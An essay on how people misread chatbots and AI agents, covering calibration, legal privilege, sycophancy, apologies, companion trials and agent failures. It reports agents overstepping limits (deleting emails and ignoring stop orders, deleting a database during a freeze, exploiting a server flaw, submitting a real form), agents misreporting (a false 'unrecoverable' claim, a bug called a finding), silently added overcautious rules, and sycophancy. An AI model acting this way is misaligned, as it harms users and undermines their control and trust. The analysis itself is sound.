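People also judge one another by how they talk. A colleague who hesitates is probably less sure than one who explains the answer at length. A language model's rough equivalent of confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, but users normally see only the words. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the words convey that probability.

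The researchers call the difference between users' confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence the *calibration gap*. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers held with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In their hypothetical example, the model gives its chosen answer a 46% probability, but a user who reads its explanation is 95% sure that the answer is right. They also measured a *discrimination gap*, the difference between how well the model and its users can tell right answers from wrong ones. Users might trust the model the right amount on average and still trust the wrong answers.

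The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, each with the model's explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. With the models' usual explanations, people tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers had the models open with words that matched their actual confidence, so that an explanation expressed doubt when the model's confidence was low.

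The overestimate would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. The researchers also expected most participants to know too little to check the answers. On an easier mix of questions, the same level of trust would have been closer to the models' actual accuracy.

People may trust long explanations because of what they have learned from other people. Someone who doesn't know a subject usually runs out of things to say about it, whereas a language model can write a long, fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. But Steyvers and colleagues can't show that this is the reason, because they did not compare these explanations with ones written by people, and a long explanation in a textbook might impress readers just as easily.

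Matching a model's words to its confidence helps only if the confidence is accurate. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested more recent commercial models and found that they were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Moore notes that people are overconfident too. In this respect, a user would be right to treat a confident model like a confident colleague and discount what it says a little.

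### Whether better models remove the mismatch

The experiments on what people expect used models from 2024 or earlier. A current model would probably solve nearly all of Dreyfuss and Raux's school problems, so anyone who expected it to succeed on the easy ones would be right. Better models remove the mismatch between expectation and performance on work like that, but people now give models much harder work, where they can still go wrong by judging a model as they would judge a person.

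Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, thinks something like this has happened. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The model built a website covering 35 major works, with notes drawn from Auden's own criticism. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but did not identify any of them on its own.

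Mollick says that such models are still uneven, but that their gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. He also says he can't always tell a weakness in the model from a difference in taste or the effect of his own vague instructions. Many human scholars have also designed courses that weren't enjoyable. Still, if a person had done months of good work on a site meant to be fun, most clients would expect them to have noticed that it wasn't.

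The research group Epoch AI has looked for such gaps more systematically, by giving models tasks its own staff do and grading the results as it would an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 it tried six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a fail, because someone has to find and fix the rest.

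One failure shows where the ability model can mislead people now. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. People make such mistakes too, but a manager would expect a researcher who could run the experiment to wonder why a fifth of the answers were blank. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement.

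A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on a new round that included their successors. Those two topped Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Someone who knew only that a model topped the index might expect it to be able to do an employee's work, as they might expect of a person who came top in every exam. A combined score can also hide a model's weak spots. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, with a record score in maths, but three points behind it in software engineering.

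GPT-6.2 Astra seems uneven in the same way. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as law, biology and chip design. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Under the ability model, whoever is better at one task is better at all of them, which isn't true of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. It isn't always true of people either. The better mathematician of two job applicants may be the worse programmer, and this wouldn't surprise a sensible employer. Epoch's results therefore show that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of an employee's work, but they don't show that models are more uneven than people.

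The gap between how AI systems perform on tests and how they perform at work is narrowing in some areas. Epoch dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first attempt. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent once completed 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept, and that Fable 5 completed 15.8%.

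Fewer mistakes don't always mean less harm, because people also change how carefully they check. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and its users, who know it is unreliable, catch nine out of ten mistakes. Wrong answers that get through then make up 2% of the total. If a later model gets only 2% wrong but people stop checking, the same share gets through. Users would save a great deal of time, but the remaining mistakes could well be the ones they least expected from such a capable model.

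## What duties and motives do people wrongly assume a chatbot has?

People expect more than correct answers from an adviser or a friend, so a chatbot can answer every question correctly and still let its user down. For example, a client expects a lawyer to keep secrets, and someone who describes a quarrel to a friend expects an honest opinion. People in these roles usually have a reason to meet such expectations, such as a licence they could lose or affection for the other person. The company behind a chatbot also has duties, but often not the ones its users assume.

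### Keeping a client's secrets

In 2025 the American executive Bradley Heppner learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation and used Anthropic's Claude to work out how he might defend himself. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. When FBI agents arrested him that November and searched his home, they took about 31 documents recording the conversations. His lawyers argued that prosecutors had no right to read them.

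The judge disagreed. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) explains that attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get legal advice, and Claude is not a lawyer. The conversations weren't confidential either, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train its models on them and to disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff also found that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, though he thought this was a closer question. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it wasn't a lawyer and recommended consulting one.

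If Heppner had discussed the same ideas with his lawyers, privilege would normally have covered the conversation. A better model would not have helped him, because the ruling did not depend on the quality of Claude's answers.

It is less clear how much he lost. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*, a Washington Post article by Waldvogel and De Vynck (2026), reports that his trial ended in May 2026 with convictions for securities fraud, wire fraud and other offences. That doesn't show the Claude documents affected the verdict. The ruling also records what his lawyers argued after his arrest, not what he believed while he was typing, and he may not have thought about confidentiality at all.

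Asking a human instead would not necessarily have protected Heppner either. If he had asked a well-read friend, prosecutors could have questioned the friend. Rakoff suggests that the law might have protected private notes that Heppner wrote for his lawyers, but says that Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with Claude.

Other judges have given AI users more protection. Their rulings mostly concern the *work product doctrine*, which stops the other side in a lawsuit from obtaining material prepared for the case. Rakoff applied it only to material prepared by lawyers or at their request. In March 2026, a federal court in Colorado held in *Morgan v. V2X* that people who represent themselves can claim this protection for their work with AI. The court called it "entirely reasonable" to expect some privacy from these tools, even for someone who knows that a company stores what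 they type. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, found this persuasive and blocked a subpoena requiring OpenAI to hand over a defendant's ChatGPT prompts about his case.

A day earlier, a Texas court had protected most of the ChatGPT conversations of a company that did have lawyers. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), who are lawyers, describe this in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* as the first such ruling in an ordinary commercial dispute. *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, from another law firm, Baker Donelson, counts at least eight rulings on these questions in about four months. All came from trial-level judges, and no appeal court had reviewed any of them, so the law is unsettled.

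The courts that protected these conversations did so because they considered the chatbot a tool, not because it had behaved like a lawyer. People generally lose work product protection if they show the material to an opponent. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan court reasoned that chatbots "are tools, not persons", so typing something into one doesn't show it to an opponent. Rakoff, by contrast, compared telling Claude something with telling any other third party.

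But thinking of the machine as mere software can also mislead people. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) describes a trademark case in which the defendant, Alan Tillman, had confidential Airbnb files. A court order required him to certify certain safeguards in writing before submitting such files to an AI system. He gave OpenAI's Codex access to them without doing so, then argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. On 2 December 2026 the judge ruled that giving access was enough. Thinking of Codex as a person would have given Tillman the right answer, because he could hardly have let a human assistant read the files and then said that he had shown them to nobody.

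Expecting confidentiality also differs from guessing when a robotaxi will brake, because a change in the law could make the expectation correct. *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (Curl and Kshirsagar, 2026) argues that Rakoff's ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that conversations with AI should have the same protection as those with a doctor or lawyer.

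Altman's company, OpenAI, argues differently when users sue it. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) quotes its argument that a user had consented to terms that let it disclose prompts to third parties. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes another case, in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

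### Confiding in a chatbot

Far more people use chatbots for emotional support than to prepare for a trial. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for this at least once a month. Participants took the chatbot's human-like empathy to mean that it was accountable as a human would be. They also wrongly believed that the rules protecting conversations with a licensed therapist, such as the US health privacy law HIPAA, covered their conversations with the chatbot.

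Here people clearly misread the chatbot, inferring from its manner that it had a duty. But the participants all came from one online platform, and there were too few of them to show how common the mistake is.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) calls users' sense of privacy illusory, partly because courts can subpoena their conversations. Its participants had told chatbots about diagnoses, trauma and money troubles, often while ostensibly using them for something else. At least one participant had compared companies' privacy policies and used Claude for anything related to mental health, believing that Anthropic protected data better.

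People may also confide in a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users who had felt that a chatbot showed empathy. Most thought that human empathy requires sharing someone's feelings and caring about them, and that AI empathy lacks both. They still told chatbots more sensitive things than they otherwise would have, because the chatbots understood their situation in depth and gave useful help.

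A belief that the chatbot cared therefore can't explain most of these disclosures. Some participants may still have expected confidentiality, since a bank clerk, for example, can owe it to customers without caring about them. Kwesi and colleagues offer another explanation, "intangible vulnerability": their participants thought emotional information was less valuable than financial details or their location. People who think they have little to lose may not ask whether the chatbot will keep what they tell it private.

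Conversations with chatbots are sometimes disclosed. Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years, though they note that police and litigants needn't present in court everything they obtain. In one case, a teenage boy sued several social media companies, saying their apps had harmed his mental health. The defence put his ChatGPT conversations into the court record, including a question about what his father had meant by a remark. In another, a student in Missouri asked ChatGPT whether anybody could know he had damaged cars in a campus car park. Police read the question after he agreed to let them search his phone.

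A person might not have kept these secrets any better. American courts often let defendants see a plaintiff's therapy records when the plaintiff claims psychological harm. If the student had texted a friend, the police would have found those messages too. The chatbot made matters worse mainly by creating a written record of something he might otherwise have said aloud or kept to himself.

People don't always want complete confidentiality. Most US states require or allow therapists to warn others when a patient threatens serious violence. OpenAI told the FBI about a Florida user who had described plans to murder his former girlfriend, and he later pleaded guilty to charges including stalking. But before a mass killing in British Columbia in February 2026, the company had banned the alleged attacker's account without telling the Canadian authorities, and Altman later apologised. Therapists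 have professional rules for such decisions, while OpenAI relies on its own software, reviewers and policies.

### Speaking for the company

Customers expect an employee at an enquiry desk to speak for the company. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling. The airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page that stated this policy.

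In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

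Moffatt would not have lost money if the chatbot had stated the policy correctly. Moffatt was also right to expect the company to take responsibility for what its chatbot told customers. The chatbot's human role may have made Moffatt less likely to open the linked page, since few people check a clerk's answer against the company manual. But the tribunal would probably have decided the case the same way if the error had been on an ordinary web page, because it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

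If the tribunal had accepted Air Canada's argument, customers might have received a sensible offer from a chatbot, such as a refund for a long delay, and then found that nobody had to honour it. Better chatbot answers wouldn't have solved this problem. The ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the case was about misleading information, not whether a chatbot can make a contract.

### Apologies

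In early January 2026, news outlets reported that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had apologised for producing a sexualised image of two young girls. A user had asked it to write a heartfelt apology. When somebody else asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, Grok wrote that too, dismissing the complaints. Kyle Orland pointed out in the technology magazine Ars Technica that neither reply was an official statement. Someone who saw only the apology could have concluded that xAI had accepted responsibility.

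A person who apologises owes the other person more than words. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) draws on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists 12 features of a full apology. For example, the person apologising accepts responsibility, has the standing to do so, feels regret and commits to not repeating the wrong. Many human apologies lack some of these features, such as the recorded apology a caller hears while on hold.

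A chatbot's apology sounds more serious than a recorded one because the model writes it for the situation. The apology can acknowledge what went wrong, and the correction that follows may be what the user needed. But a promise to do better does not by itself change the model, and it may have no effect after the conversation ends. Some philosophers call a chatbot's statements *quasi-testimony* because the system arguably has no beliefs or intentions to report.

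Ashktorab and colleagues asked 162 people to choose between apologies in three invented conversations, after a chatbot suggested stereotyped careers, made up a reference or got a booking time wrong. The apologies were a bare "I'm sorry", an explanation of what caused the mistake, or an expression of empathy. People generally preferred explanations, but they favoured empathy after the stereotyped career advice and had no clear preference after the made-up reference.

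The experiment shows which apologies people like, but not whether they believe the chatbot is sorry. A correction followed every apology, and participants judged the apologies on behalf of a fictional user. The preference for explanations could still cause trouble outside the experiment. The researchers wrote the explanations, whereas a real chatbot would have to produce its own, and its account of why it made a mistake may not be true.

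### Explaining its own behaviour

People treat someone's account of their own actions as evidence because that person was there and remembers at least some of what happened. A language model can write an equally convincing account without having access to the process it describes. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how a small Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave an incorrect explanation, describing the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the one.

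Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also leave out what influenced them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by another Anthropic team, describes an experiment that slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. Both experiments used models more than a year old, so we can't tell from them how often current models do this.

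Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people, too, confidently give reasons for choices that something else influenced. A manager who asks an employee why a report was late should therefore allow for some invention. But the employee usually knows whether she was ill that week, and the manager can hold her accountable for her answer. A chatbot that says it left out a source because the source was unreliable may never have considered the source. To find out what happened, users need to check the records of what the system did or repeat the request with one thing changed.

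### When a friend agrees

Asking a friend about a quarrel is useful because the friend might disagree. Suppose Ana thinks she and her sister are equally likely to be in the right. Her friend agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong. If the friend agrees, the chance that Ana is right rises from 50% to 67%. Suppose a chatbot instead agrees with her 98% of the time when she is right and 90% of the time when she is wrong. If the chatbot agrees, the chance rises only to 52%. If Ana gives its agreement the same weight as her friend's, she will overestimate the chance that she is right.

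| | Friend | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when Ana is right | 80% | 98% |
| Agrees when Ana is wrong | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that Ana is right if it or they agree | 67% | 52% |
| Chance that Ana is right if it or they disagree | 25% | 17% |

In this example, the chatbot's rare disagreement would be more informative than the friend's. Ana can use this only if she knows how readily each of them agrees.

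*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) explains how training can produce it. Developers ask people to rate a model's replies, then adjust the model towards replies that score well. People like to hear that they are right, so they rate replies that agree with them higher, and the model learns to agree. According to the paper, users typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

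In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody. The team then ran two experiments to measure the effects, with 1,604 participants in all. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

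Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the quarrel. They also rated these replies as higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured people's intentions, not whether they later made up with the other person, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. But the researchers assigned the replies at random, so the difference in willingness to make peace came from the replies and not from the kinds of quarrel people described.

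Sycophancy looks like a fault in the machine, since an adviser's job includes giving an honest opinion. OpenAI treated it as a fault in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. Cao and colleagues report that the company acknowledged the model had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". If a developer eliminated sycophancy, most of the harm it causes would disappear, even if users' expectations stayed the same.

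A developer that measures quality by users' ratings will judge the flattering model to be better at its job. Dohnány and colleagues call this *proxy failure*, in which training improves what the developer measures while worsening what the measure was supposed to represent. The harm also depends partly on what the user expects. Ana would lose little by talking to the flattering chatbot if she knew how rarely it disagreed.

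Even an honest chatbot would differ from a friend in ways that affect how much its agreement should count. It usually knows only Ana's side of the story, whereas her friend may have met her sister. Ana would get three partly independent opinions from three friends, but may just get the same opinion three times if she asks the same model three times. Her sister may also be asking that model and being told that she, not Ana, is right.

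### When agreement feeds a delusion

The consequences can be much worse when the belief is a delusion. Dohnány and colleagues, who include practising psychiatrists, propose that chatbot and user can reinforce each other. The user expresses a suspicion, the chatbot supports it, and the user returns with a stronger version, which the model then draws on for its next reply. They say two of them have met patients with emerging psychosis and mania whose chatbot use seemed to follow this pattern.

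To test the idea, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a more or less paranoid user and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. But no real user took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot which character to play, in some cases one that encouraged paranoia. The simulation therefore shows that the model can take part in such a loop, but it doesn't measure how often a person would.

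A chatbot can influence users who don't believe it is conscious. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study that measured how far people changed their answers to general knowledge questions. People's beliefs about the chatbot's intelligence predicted this better than their beliefs about its consciousness. This makes sense, because people accept facts from sources that seem knowledgeable, and they can believe an encyclopaedia without thinking it has feelings. The result may not apply to delusions, which are very different from general knowledge. But a reminder that a chatbot has no feelings may have little effect on someone who trusts it because it seems clever.

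### Whether the chatbot cares

A friend who listens sympathetically will usually go on caring after the conversation. A chatbot can respond just as sympathetically without any such concern. To find out whether this harms people, researchers have run randomised trials, which give more reliable answers than surveys of existing chatbot users.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from MIT and OpenAI, reports the largest of the early trials. Over four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Those who had personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than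 text users, but this advantage faded among heavy users.

The trial's best-known result is that people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people. But the researchers did not assign how long people spent talking to it, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. According to Dohnány and colleagues, a small group of the most isolated participants accounted for the bad outcomes in this trial and a related study.

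In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. If the two groups were about equal in size, the trial would probably have detected an effect of 0.4 standard deviations but could easily have missed a smaller one. The heaviest users also spend far more than ten minutes a day talking to chatbots.

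In the same trial, people who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it affected their relationships more. The researchers did not control how human the chatbot seemed to each person, so this does not show that seeing it as human caused the effect. People who wanted company may simply have noticed more changes in their social lives.

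In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. The experiments lasted a week at most, too short to show whether a companion eventually takes the place of friends.

A chatbot designed for therapy produced larger improvements. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Depression fell by about 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations more among those who used it than among those on a waiting list. Comparisons with waiting lists tend to make treatments look good, because people on the lists know they are not being treated. Clinicians also monitored Therabot's conversations,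 which they don't do for an ordinary companion app.

These trials don't support the claim that talking to a chatbot generally makes people lonelier, though they don't settle whether it harms a minority who use it heavily. Writing on ethics has concentrated on the risks. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed this writing and found little experimental work connecting human-like design to practical advice. They also found writers who argue that human-like chatbots can support wellbeing and help people recover from trauma.

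Cao and colleagues' interviews suggest that people can benefit from feeling heard by a chatbot without mistaking it for a person. The mistaken expectation matters more when someone relies on the chatbot to do something only a caring person would do, such as ringing a relative if the user stops sending messages.

People can also be hurt if they count on their relationship with a chatbot lasting. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play, and many users said their companions had become cold or seemed like somebody else. Some described the change as a bereavement. The new version may have answered questions as well as the old one, but the company had changed a character these users thought of as a partner, for reasons that had nothing to do with them.

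## What goes wrong when an AI agent is treated as a human assistant?

An AI agent may send an email or delete a file before anyone notices a misunderstanding, whereas someone who gets a wrong idea from a chatbot still decides what to do next.

Principals, the people who hand work over to an agent, may expect it to remember standing instructions, stop and ask when something blocks its way, and know roughly how far a request extends, as a human assistant would. Outsiders, such as a principal's client, see only what the agent sends them and may assume that a person thought about it first.

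### How an agent loses an instruction

A language model doesn't remember one step of a job when it starts the next. Before each step, the agent's software sends the model a record of the job so far, including the user's instructions, the emails or files the agent has read and the results of its actions. The model uses this record to produce the next action.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its *context window*). When the record gets too long, many agents shorten it by *compaction*, which replaces the older text with a summary written by a model. If the summary leaves out an instruction that the software hasn't stored elsewhere, the model continues as if it had never received that instruction.

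Suppose an agent's context window holds 200,000 words and each email has 300. A test inbox of 100 emails comes to 30,000 words, so everything fits, including a rule against deleting anything. A real inbox of 5,000 emails comes to 1.5 million words. If each compaction reduces the full window to a 2,000-word summary, the agent will need seven compactions to get through the inbox. Even if each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the rule, it would survive all seven only about 70% of the time.

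Human assistants rarely forget the most important rule of a job just because they have read a lot of emails. A person who had half forgotten it would probably hesitate before deleting hundreds of messages. If a human assistant has followed a rule for weeks on a small inbox, it is sensible to trust them with a large one. The same record is much weaker evidence for trusting an agent, because the small inbox may never have filled the agent's context window.

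A software update can also make an agent lose its earlier reasoning, which an employer would not expect to happen to a human assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about the company's programming agent to three changes, one of which was an optimisation that dropped the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic had fixed all three by 20 April.

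### The inbox that was too big

Summer Yue directs alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, working to make AI systems do what people intend. According to TechBriefly (2026), she reported in February 2026 that OpenClaw, an AI agent she was trying out, had deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox.

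The programmer Simon Willison describes the screenshots Yue posted. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals. The agent carried on, and a note in its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the agent lost her instruction in the process, but she wasn't certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. CoClaw, a site about the software, notes that public evidence doesn't independently confirm that compaction was the cause.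 Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her orders to stop, which were only minutes old.

A competent human assistant would not have deleted the emails, and would certainly have stopped when told to. It is easy to see the case as a plain failure, because Yue gave a clear instruction and the agent broke it. The software was defective whatever she expected of it. If it had kept the instruction, or stopped when ordered to, she would have lost little or nothing.

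Yue's posts show that she relied on the results of weeks of testing, but not why. She may have misread the agent by expecting it to behave like a human assistant. If she had expected the rule to become less reliable as the inbox grew, she could have withheld the power to delete. But people also assume that ordinary software will work on a large scale after testing it on a small one, without thinking of it as a person. Yue's profession also makes it unlikely that she simply took the agent for a human assistant.

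### The database deleted during a freeze

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent wrote the code. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted a live database of business contacts. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that this happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

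SFist (2025) reports that the agent then claimed it had "panicked". That claim is no better evidence of what caused the mistake than other explanations models give of their own mistakes.

A competent human engineer wouldn't have been changing the database at all during a freeze, so this was mostly plain failure. Human engineers do sometimes delete live databases, for instance by typing a command into the wrong window. Tom's Hardware reports that before the deletion, Lemkin had complained of "rogue changes, lies, code overwrites, and making up fake data". At the end of the eighth day he still seemed positive about the agent because it was good at discussing ideas and writing, but those strengths were little evidence that it would respect a freeze.

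Lemkin knew that Replit's agent was software. The Stack quotes him calling Replit "a tool, with flaws like every tool", before asking how anyone could use it if it "ignores all orders". A person can know that an agent is software and still expect it to follow orders, and only that expectation creates a risk. Human engineers usually obey an announced freeze because they understand the reason for it and would be in trouble for breaking it. The agent received the freeze only as text that could influence its actions, and it was still able to change the database.

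Misreading the agent may have mattered more after the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data, and he seemed to believe it, according to The Stack. Yet Replit's documentation described a way to return an app to an earlier state, including its database. A human engineer who says that data can't be recovered has usually tried to recover it, or at least looked up how, but a language model can write the same sentence without doing either. If Lemkin had given up because of the agent's claim, he would have lost data that still existed. Replit eventually recovered it, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a repost of an article about the case.

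### When something blocks the way

A locked door usually tells a human assistant to go back and ask. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that went on instead. The company sorted the cases it found into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
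- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid limits in the tool it used to fetch web pages.

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company considers the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

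凤凰网's *Anthropic自曝家丑* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's account of an unreleased research model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by mistake, so the model went to the website that hosts the official form and submitted it there. A human trainee who couldn't open a practice tax return would not file a real one, because they would know the purpose was to practise even if the instruction only said to fill in the form.

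Some workarounds are closer to human behaviour. Office workers borrow a colleague's password or send files through a private email account when the official system gets in their way. A human assistant might well use a link shortener if a tool rejected a long address, and the employer might be pleased. But most assistants would recognise that exploiting a flaw in somebody else's server is breaking in. The human comparison therefore gives different answers for different kinds of workaround, and an employer who expected assistants to stop and ask at every restriction would sometimes be wrong about people too.

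Anthropic treats persistence as a fault and says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. On this view, an agent that breaks into a server to finish a task is bad at its job, even if nobody misread it. Another explanation is that the people who set the task left part of it unsaid because a person would have understood it. Someone who expected the agent to treat a missing form as an obstacle to get around would have added "and if it doesn't load, stop". OpenAI also disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone intended.

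AI agents may get round restrictions too rarely for most users to learn about it from experience. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found the model doing this in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. If the rate were one in 10,000, someone who watched 1,000 responses would have about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. A company whose agents produce a million responses a day would have about 100 cases daily.

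### Rules that nobody asked for

An agent can also go wrong by being stricter than its principal wanted. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a number of users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating service Keeper, had asked for features that filtered people by race and estimated their IQ. He said that Claude "silently added rules to ignore users' explicit skin-tone preferences", and that it seemed to agree to the race policy, then removed it without telling anyone.

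If a human programmer had done that, Kozloski would have been right to call it sabotage. A programmer who objected to the feature could have refused openly, so one who agreed, then took it out and kept quiet, would almost certainly have a hidden motive. Anthropic's spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, said that on long tasks Claude can stick too rigidly to rules it has made for itself, which the company calls "overcaution". It may then follow such a rule and fail to mention it, without any plan to deceive.

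Pearl's article doesn't settle which explanation is right, and the evidence for Kozloski's case is his own description. Under either explanation, the machine failed, because his users would have received a different service from the one he ordered. But the reason for the failure affects what a user should do next. Another user, Pietro Schirano, set his system to send any work meant for Claude to rival models. If Arbus is right, Schirano could instead have asked Claude to list its own rules and remove them.

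Users also had a good reason to be suspicious that didn't depend on mistaking Claude for a person. In June 2026 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that made it less effective at certain tasks without telling the user. This was a deliberate choice by the company, not the model, and Anthropic later apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

### Calling an agent an employee

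These cases are anecdotes, mostly told by the people who lost something or by the company responsible, so they can't show whether thinking of an agent as a colleague makes people less careful. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment on managers in human resources and finance, reported in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*.

They first surveyed 1,261 managers. Of these, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts, and 31% said its leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate. The paper gives the example of an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which handles a company's invoices and has a job title and monthly performance reviews.

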